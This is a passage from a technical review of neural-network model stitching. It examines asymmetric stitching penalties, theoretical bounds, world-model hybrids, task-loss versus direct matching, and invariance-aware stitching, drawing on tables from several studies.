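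Even with both assumptions, a zero penalty doesn't guarantee that the source has all the information the receiver has. Suppose the receiver's activations contain noisy copies of both bits, each correct 75% of the time, and its late layers assign a 75% probability to each copy being correct. The source contains an exact copy of the first bit and no information about the second. If the stitch layer passes on the first bit and a constant in place of the second, the loss on the first bit falls from 0.81 to 0.42 bits and the loss on the second rises from 0.81 to 1.21. The total is 1.62 bits before and after, so the penalty is zero. The paper's proof rules out such cases by assuming, in effect, that the source has no more information about the label than the receiver's activations do.

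A second result replaces unlimited stitch layers with a chosen family, such as linear maps, and no longer requires the late layers to be optimal. It equates the penalty in cross-entropy with "usable" conditional information, which counts only what the given late layers and stitch layers can exploit. But the proof assumes that the penalty is never negative. Without that assumption, the paper's definition gives

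> usable information = max(0, penalty)

The theory assigns a value of zero both to a source that matches the receiver's own early layers and to one that greatly improves on them. It can therefore describe a direction that fails, but not the gains that Bansal and colleagues found.

The paper uses the lower of the two directions' relative accuracies as its similarity score. In the toy case these are 133% and 75%, so the similarity is 75%. Taking the lower value prevents a misleading success in one direction from raising the score, but the score doesn't show which network is the better source.

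To see how common asymmetry is, the researchers stitched the layers of fully connected and convolutional networks on five image datasets, comparing all intermediate layers of every pair of models. The difference between the two directions was most often near zero but was large for many pairs. They attribute the large differences to lost information, but the comparison mixes layers of different depths, so processing skipped by the stitch could also contribute. If the stitch layer had unlimited capacity, an early layer could always replace a later layer of the same network, because the stitch layer could reproduce the processing in between. But Hernandez and colleagues found that this was the direction in which simple stitch layers failed.

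Asymmetry also depends on how detailed the task is. If the label in the toy case were only the first bit, both directions would work perfectly. The researchers observed something similar on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. With the same frozen early layers, similarity was almost always at least as high for the 20 groups as for the 100 classes.

### What the kernel-alignment bounds say about direction

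Because CKA is symmetric, it gives the toy case's strong and weak networks the same score in both directions (0.625, with each bit coded as −1 or 1). *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that two other common measures are also symmetric, and uses the asymmetric measure cycle-kNN instead. Cycle-kNN goes from an example to its nearest neighbours in one network, then to their neighbours in the other, and counts how often this leads back to the starting example. But it doesn't involve any late layers, so it can't show whether a receiver could use the activations.

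Insulla and colleagues' (February 2025) upper bound on the penalty can differ by direction, because swapping the networks can change both ε, the error of the best linear match, and κ, the receiver's stretch factor. For example, a stitch from a narrow network to a wide one has limited rank, which can raise ε in that direction only.

However, the bound only limits how large the penalty can be in each direction. In the toy case with the −1 and 1 coding, ε is 0.75 both ways, because the strong network can't predict the weak network's random mistakes and the weak network can't correct them. The upper bound on the penalty is therefore positive in both directions, although the actual penalty in one of them is −25 points. Insulla and colleagues note that well-aligned activations can be stitched, but that stitching can also succeed without alignment.

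They also prove a lower bound. If every combination of a stitch layer and the receiver's late layers is a function that the source's own late layers could have learned, then

> penalty ≥ best error possible for the source's architecture − receiver's error

They give this condition for "stitching forward", from a layer far from the output to one closer to it. In a network without skip connections, it can also hold for two cuts at the same depth, because a linear stitch layer can merge into the next layer. The theorem concerns squared error, but the same reasoning applies to the toy case. There, the strong and weak networks' accuracies give limits of +25 and −25 points, which the two hybrids reach exactly.

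If both networks are as good as their architectures allow, the two limits are equal and opposite. The penalties in the two directions then can't both be negative, and stitching a worse network into a better one must carry a penalty of at least the difference between them. Mai and colleagues found negative penalties in both directions, −18.3 and −25.5 points, when they joined DINOv2 and SigLIP2 at layer 22 and tested the hybrids on satellite images, where neither model was near the best its architecture could do. Two negative penalties are therefore a sign that the stitch layer has improved something other than the match between the networks.

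The lower bound doesn't apply to the triangle that Hernandez and colleagues found. A hybrid that joins late source layers to early receiver layers does more processing than either network alone, so the source's late layers may not be able to express the same function.

### World models that have to plan

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested stitching on world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to actions. Each model has a frozen image encoder and a six-layer transformer, the predictor, which forecasts the encoder's features for the next frame. A planner tries out sequences of actions inside the model and picks those that should lead closest to a goal. It plans five steps ahead, and each prediction is the input for the next, so small errors can accumulate.

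The team trained separate predictors on features from DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and tested the hybrids on two navigation tasks, PointMaze and Wall. They trained a two-layer network between the two halves and another after the receiver's last layer, which makes the hybrids more flexible than ones with a single linear stitch layer.

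On their own, the models succeeded in the following shares of trials.

| Model | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 100% | 90% |
| SigLIP | 100% | 86% |
| MAE | 88% | 56% |

The next table gives the hybrids' success rates and the penalties calculated from them, assuming that the hybrids used the small version of DINOv2, the study's reference model.

| Source → receiver | PointMaze | Penalty (points) | Wall | Penalty (points) |
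|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP | 90% | +10 | 62% | +24 |
| SigLIP → DINOv2 | 76% | +24 | 64% | +26 |
| DINOv2 → MAE | 84% | +4 | 42% | +14 |
| MAE → DINOv2 | 74% | +26 | 2% | +88 |
| SigLIP → MAE | 88% | 0 | 50% | +6 |
| MAE → SigLIP | 72% | +28 | 0% | +86 |

All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 trials each. The standard error would then be up to 7 percentage points, so the small difference between DINOv2 and SigLIP on Wall could be chance. MAE's failure as a source on Wall is far too large to be chance.

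Li and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to MAE being a weaker planner on Wall. In their view, the trained adapters can align two sets of features but can't supply information that MAE's early layers lack, and repeated predictions make the mismatch worse. Missing information may contribute, but it can't explain a success rate near zero, because MAE's own last three layers reach 56% from the same activations at the cut. (The paper's text gives 66%, which would make the gap larger.) Much of the failure must come from the way the DINOv2 and SigLIP layers process those activations, from poorly trained adapters, or from errors that grow over the five steps.

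Growing errors can turn a modest difference between directions into a large one. Suppose each step adds an error of size e and multiplies the error already present by g. After five steps the total is

> e × (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴)

With g = 1 this is 5e, but with g = 2 it is 31e. Two hybrids could therefore make equally accurate first predictions and still differ greatly as planners. Measuring the prediction error after one step and after five would show whether this happened.

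Stitching MAE's predictor to itself with the same adapters would also help identify the cause. If the stitched model still succeeded in about half the trials on Wall, the adapters could work over several steps, and the problem would more likely be in the other models' late layers. Failure would make the adapters the more likely cause. The study's results table includes no self-stitched models.

The choice of cut may also have put MAE at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues compared cuts only for DINOv2 → SigLIP, where success on Wall rose from 30% with a cut after the first layer to 38% after the second and 62% after the third. They then cut after the third layer for every other pair, without checking whether MAE's features became usable at a different depth.

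## How the result depends on the way the stitch layer is trained

Nearly all the low penalties from 2021 come from task loss matching, which places no limit on how unusual the receiver's input can become. A low penalty could therefore mean that the stitch layer has found an unusual way to make the receiver output the right class, even though the two networks have little in common. In a 2025 AAAI paper, Balogh and Jelasity argued that this is common and that direct matching is a better basis for comparing networks.

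### Recognizing the same layer

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) for CIFAR-10, each from a different random initialization. The ResNets averaged 93.6% accuracy and the transformers 88.9%. They joined every block to every other block, both within each network and between networks of the same architecture. They fitted each stitch layer by direct matching on 100 images and, for a second set of results, trained it for another 30 epochs on the task loss. They used relative accuracy as the similarity score.

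A sensible similarity score should pass two checks. Each layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer at the same position in a network that differs only in its seed. The table gives the share of layers that passed. It also includes CKA and a version of direct matching scored only on how closely the mapped activations fit the receiver's, not on accuracy.

| Score | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Other network, ResNet-18 | Other network, ViT-Ti |
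|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, relative accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, closeness of fit | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Picking a layer at random | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

With task loss matching, more than a third of the ResNet layers and about three quarters of the transformer layers appear more similar to some other layer than to themselves. This is odd because, when a layer is stitched to itself, training starts from a stitch layer that passes the activations through unchanged.

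Near-ties probably explain much of this. Hernandez and colleagues had already found that late layers work well when stitched into much earlier ones, which means many hybrids have almost the same accuracy. On 10,000 test images, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point can determine which layer ranks first. The failed checks show that the penalty is poor at ranking layers, not that its value for any particular pair is wrong.

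The transformer results between networks are also weaker evidence against task loss matching than they look, because other methods do poorly there too. Direct matching does hardly better than a random pick, and CKA finds the right layer only about a third of the time.

(The count of 22,880 stitch layers behind the table implies that Balogh and Jelasity joined each of the 45 pairs of networks in one direction only. The experiment therefore can't show whether direct matching preserves the differences between directions.)

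### A detector for unfamiliar activations

Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that task loss matching produces out-of-distribution activations, unlike those that the receiver's own early layers produce. Hernandez and colleagues had suspected this, but their comparison of squared errors was inconclusive. Balogh and Jelasity instead built a separate detector for each layer.

1. Run CIFAR-10 images through the receiver up to the cut and record its activations.
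2. Train a new classifier to predict each image's class from those activations. The classifier is a full ResNet-18 or nearly a full ViT-Ti.
3. Turn the classifier's scores for the C classes, f₁ to f_C, into a single number called the energy:

> energy = −log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_C))

The energy is low when at least one class has a high score.

4. Train the classifier further so that familiar and unfamiliar inputs get different energies. The familiar inputs are the receiver's activations for synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones are its activations for a collection of unrelated images. Alongside the usual classification loss, the training minimizes

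> max(0, energy of familiar + 25)² + max(0, −7 − energy of unfamiliar)²

which pushes familiar energies below −25 and unfamiliar ones above −7.

5. Calculate the energies of the stitched activations and of the receiver's own. The result is the probability that a random stitched activation has a higher energy than a random activation of the receiver's own. At 0.5 the detector can't tell them apart, and at 1 it separates them perfectly.

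After task loss matching, the detector separated the two sets completely for most combinations of layers, even though the hybrids were usually accurate. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. In the transformers, and near the end of the ResNets, even corresponding layers produced out-of-distribution activations. After direct matching, by contrast, the activations looked in-distribution whenever the hybrids were accurate.

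Resizing grids between distant ResNet layers could have caused the strange activations. To check, Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet whose grid stays the same size throughout, and the pattern remained.

The detector shows that the stitched activations are distinguishable from normal ones, but not that the receiver processes them abnormally, because they may differ only in directions that don't affect its late layers. Balogh and Jelasity first tried detectors with the same architecture as the receiver's remaining layers. For deep layers, these detectors could classify the activations but were very poor at detecting unfamiliar ones. The receiver's late layers may be similarly insensitive to the difference.

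### Low CKA with unchanged accuracy

A 2021 experiment by Csiszárik and colleagues shows how large such differences can be. They stitched a ResNet three times as wide as the standard one to itself and pushed the CKA between the altered activations and the network's own below 0.7, while keeping its accuracy almost unchanged. By this measure, the altered activations were less like the network's own than those of a typical network trained from another seed.

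Csiszárik and colleagues presented this as a warning about CKA, but it applies equally to the stitching penalty. If accuracy can stay high despite such a large change in the activations, high accuracy can't establish that two sets of activations are alike. The experiment also illustrates Insulla and colleagues' theoretical point that stitching can succeed without alignment.

In the low-CKA experiment, the source and the receiver were the same network, so the source had all the information the late layers needed. A low penalty would be more misleading if the source had learned something entirely different from the receiver.

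### Networks that rely on different cues

Such cases exist, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, demonstrated with networks that represent very different information and can still be stitched. Their main experiments use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with colored backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18s on four versions of the data:

- Correlated: each digit always has the same background color, so either cue gives the label.
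- Digit: the colors are random and the label is the digit.
- Color: the digits are random and the label is the color.
- Color-only: the images are plain patches of color, with no digit.

They then trained and tested the stitch layers on the correlated images. They used the same stitch layer as Bansal and colleagues. The table gives the results for a cut before the first residual block, averaged over five initializations. The digit network alone is 97.8% accurate on these images.

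| Other network | Accuracy alone | As source, digit network as receiver | Penalty (points) | As receiver, digit network as source | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | −2.1 | 98.1% | +1.8 |
| Color | 100% | 99.9% | −2.1 | 100% | 0 |
| Color-only | 68.6% | 99.9% | −2.1 | 98.5% | −29.9 |

A source network that has never processed a digit improves a network that relies on digits. Taken literally, the last row would also mean that each network's early layers are better than the other's. Smith and colleagues call this a contradiction and conclude that the penalty can't rank networks by quality.

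Much of the 2.1-point gain in accuracy also appears in the controls. Stitching the digit network to itself raises its accuracy by 1.7 points, to 99.5%. Stitching an untrained source into the digit network also gives higher accuracy than the digit network alone. Color information passes easily through random weights, and a stitch layer trained on images whose color reveals the label can use it.

These controls explain the negative penalties but don't solve the underlying problem. Real datasets also contain several cues that predict the label, and a low penalty doesn't show which ones each network uses.

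The color network might still have carried some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues ran a stricter version. They stitched a color-only source network to a receiver trained on ordinary grey digits, and trained the stitch layer on color patches alone. The hybrid was 100% accurate at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. The images contained no digits, so the receiver's late layers were sorting colors into classes they had learned as digits.

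However, an untrained source also reached 100% at every cut in this test, and a linear classifier could separate the ten colors perfectly from an untrained network's activations. The result is therefore little evidence of what the source learned in training. It does show that a receiver's late layers can act as a readout for classes they never learned.

Restricting the stitch layer doesn't solve the problem. Smith and colleagues penalized the size of its weights, which favors sparse matrices. They compared a color source feeding a digit receiver with the color network stitched to itself. With a moderate penalty and a cut before the third block, the mismatched pair was 99.8% accurate and the self-stitch was 88.2% accurate. A stronger penalty reduced both accuracies.

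### Birdsong, noise and clusters

Smith and colleagues also stitched ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and other data. One network had trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose images have altered textures, so it had to rely on shape. Another had learned to recognize ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. In the last test, they replaced the source network with artificial activations made of noise.

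The table gives accuracy on the source's task for a cut before each block and before the final linear layer. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the receiver's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Source → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Linear layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
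| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

The birdsong result is less surprising given that the hybrid exceeds the baseline only at the last cut. At that cut, the receiver contributes a single linear layer, so the hybrid is close to a linear probe of the ImageNet network. Accuracy on photographs falls quickly as more of the birdsong network is kept.

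The stylized source fails at every cut by this baseline, but Smith and colleagues point out that it would pass at every cut if the baseline were the ImageNet network's accuracy on stylized images, which is only 7.2%. When two networks have different tasks, whether the source passes can depend entirely on the choice of baseline.

The noise is harder to dismiss because it works before the third block, when much of the ImageNet network still remains. Smith and colleagues made it by picking a random point in activation space for each class and scattering examples closely around that point. The points are unrelated to images and resemble a trained network's activations only in that examples of one class lie together, apart from the others.

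A little linear algebra shows why that can be enough. Suppose each input is a single vector, and let μ₁ to μ_C be the centers of the clusters. If the centers are linearly independent, then for any targets t₁ to t_C there is a matrix S with

> Sμ_c = t_c for every class c

The targets can be any vectors that the receiver assigns to the right classes, such as its own average activation for each class. If the clusters are tight, their members also land near the targets. Fitting the stitch layer requires only knowing which class each cluster represents.

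A 1×1 convolution has less freedom than this because it applies the same matrix at every grid position. That may be why noise fails at the first two cuts of the ImageNet network, although Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have helped.

Two more tests support the clustering explanation. In one, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that the correct answer for an image of a 7 was 8. This worked at the later cuts but less well at the early ones, where the classes are less well separated. In the other, they widened the noise clusters before the third block of a digit network whose own accuracy was 98%.

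| Radius of the noise clusters | Accuracy of the hybrid |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 97.3% |
| 0.99 | 96.4% |
| 1.0 | 96.0% |

By choosing the radius, one can therefore produce a negative penalty, a zero penalty or a positive one, all from noise.

For trained networks, this argument applies to late cuts, as the stitches between CIFAR-10 and house-number networks already suggested. At the middle cuts, the clusters don't exist yet, so the stitch layer can't simply relabel them, and the receiver's late layers have to do part of the separating. Clustering alone therefore doesn't explain low penalties between seeds at those cuts well.

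Smith and colleagues go further and argue that stitching supports no meaningful conclusion either way, since a failure may only mean that training missed a good map. Balogh and Jelasity still consider a failure of task loss matching suitable evidence of a lack of similarity, because the method has so much freedom to find a map that works. This inference requires a well-trained stitch layer, and Mai and colleagues' experiments with large vision models show how badly stitching can perform without one.

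### Direct matching as a replacement

Direct matching trains the stitch layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations, which leaves it little freedom to produce strange ones. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether direct matching still tracks what a layer can do. As an independent measure of function, they trained a linear classifier on each layer and recorded its accuracy.

In one test they removed information from a layer by reducing the rank of its activations, and checked whether the similarity score fell along with the classifier's accuracy. In the other they compared layers across networks trained from different seeds, where a good score should depend on depth but not on the seed. Running both tests on two architectures and three datasets gave twelve rank correlations for each score. The lowest was 0.86 for the relative accuracy of direct matching and 0.63 for CKA. For the version of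 direct matching that measures only closeness of fit, one correlation was not significant. They did not include task loss matching in this comparison.

However, direct matching is too strict at some cuts, as its collapses in the 2021 seed experiments showed. A low penalty under direct matching is stronger evidence of similarity than one under task loss matching, but a high penalty is weaker evidence of a difference.

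### Matching the later layers as well

In the work they presented at ICML 2026, Athanasiadis and colleagues propose functional latent alignment as a compromise. With h_l(x) for the hybrid's activations at layer l for image x, and g_l(x) for the receiver's own, the mismatch that this loss adds up from the cut onwards is

> ‖h_l(x) − g_l(x)‖ / ‖g_l(x)‖

The term for the cut is the same as direct matching, except for the division. The terms for later layers penalize errors that grow as they pass through the receiver. Final feature matching constrains only the last features, so the intermediate ones can differ.

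Athanasiadis and colleagues also use agreement in place of relative accuracy. If g and h are the class probabilities that the receiver and the hybrid give for an image, it is

> (g · h) / max(g · g, h · h)

For example, if the receiver gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% and the hybrid gives them 60% and 40%, the most likely class is the same for both, but the agreement is 0.58/0.82, or about 71%.

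These changes alone don't solve the problem of different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a source on CIFAR-10 images with a small colored mark whose color indicates the class. This network does only slightly better than chance on unmarked images, so it has learned little besides the mark. Using marked images, they stitched it into a receiver trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. In the deep layers, the hybrid agreed closely with the receiver whether the stitch layer learned from labels, the receiver's outputs, its activations at the cut or its activations at all later layers.

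In a second experiment, the source was trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on CIFAR-10, both without the marks, which were added only when the stitch layer was trained. Reliance on the marks was measured as agreement on test images with the correct marks minus agreement when the marks were swapped between classes. The stitch layer relied on the marks under all four training methods, so even direct matching can learn a connection that neither network contains.

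### Training on images that the source confuses

The proposed remedy is invariance-aware stitching, the test on artificial images that revealed differences between seeds and between SimCLR and supervised networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues made one artificial image for each training image, adjusting each in 200 small steps. If the receiver responds differently to the artificial images, the stitch layer is trained on the wrong targets.

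The method needs a target from the receiver. Training on the correct labels gives about the same results as ordinary stitching, because each artificial image keeps the label of the image it imitates. Athanasiadis and colleagues use this to check that the artificial images still carry the right information for the source.

When the stitch layer was trained on targets from the receiver, agreement for the source that relied on colored marks quickly fell to chance. It fell more sharply than agreement for SimCLR or another seed. In the experiment with unfamiliar marks, reliance on those marks dropped sharply, often to almost zero.

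### The cost of a stricter test

Invariance-aware stitching can fail even when a perfect stitch layer exists. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a ViT-Base trained on 100 ImageNet classes to itself and trained the stitch layer to match the receiver's outputs. An identity layer would have solved the task, but training didn't find it, which they count as a failed sanity check. The same problem occurred to a lesser degree with ResNet-18 on these images. Low agreement between two different networks in that setting could therefore result from a failure to train the stitch layer well.

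The source network also processes the artificial images differently from the originals. The team found little divergence on CIFAR-10, but on the larger ImageNet pictures it was noticeable by the early or middle layers.

No target worked best in every case. In transformers, matching the receiver's outputs generally gave the highest agreement but let through more of the unfamiliar marks. For ViT-Tiny, direct matching kept the marks out most effectively but generally gave lower agreement than functional latent alignment. A procedure strict enough to exclude every accidental connection may also exclude genuine ones.

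A deeper objection to the standard itself is that two networks could be interchangeable on every photograph and still fail this test, because they respond differently to images that started as noise. That failure is irrelevant to someone who wants to swap parts between networks, but it matters a good deal to the claim that the networks have learned the same features. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of functional similarity exists to settle which method is right.

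### Earlier results under the newer methods

Only some of the patterns from 2021 have been measured again with a stricter method. "None found" in the table means a search found no published measurement.

| Pattern | Direct matching | Invariance-aware stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | Csiszárik and colleagues; Balogh and Jelasity; Athanasiadis and colleagues | Athanasiadis and colleagues |
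| More data or longer training | None found | None found |
| Equal widths, from 1× to 4× | None found | None found |
| Wide source, narrow receiver | Language models only (Chen and colleagues) | None found |
| SimCLR and supervised | Athanasiadis and colleagues | Athanasiadis and colleagues |
| SwAV or DINO source on ImageNet | None found | None found |
| Coarse or random labels | None found | None found |
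| Robust and ordinary networks | Athanasiadis and colleagues | Athanasiadis and colleagues |
| Large pretrained vision models | Mai and colleagues | None found |

The results for different random seeds have held up best. However, at late layers of ResNets, the lowest penalties from task loss matching rely partly on activations that the receiving network would not normally produce.

Csiszárik and colleagues reported accuracy only after training the stitch layer on the task loss, so the trend with width for equally wide networks has been shown only for this method. Measuring the same hybrids before that training would be informative, because wide networks have larger stitch layers, which have more freedom to produce unusual activations.

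The negative penalties from better sources also come from task loss matching, but direct matching could in principle reproduce them. In the toy case with two bits, the weak network's copy of the second bit is right 75% of the time. The least-squares map from the strong network predicts the average value of that copy, which is 0.25 when the true bit is 0 and 0.75 when it is 1. This averages out the weak network's random mistakes, so if its late layers treat anything above 0.5 as a 1, they get every bit right and the penalty is −25 points.

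This improvement in accuracy would count as a difference between the networks under the agreement score, because the improved hybrid gives the same answer as the weak network in only 75% of cases. Any repeat of the data and width experiments with invariance-aware stitching would therefore need to report accuracy as well as agreement.
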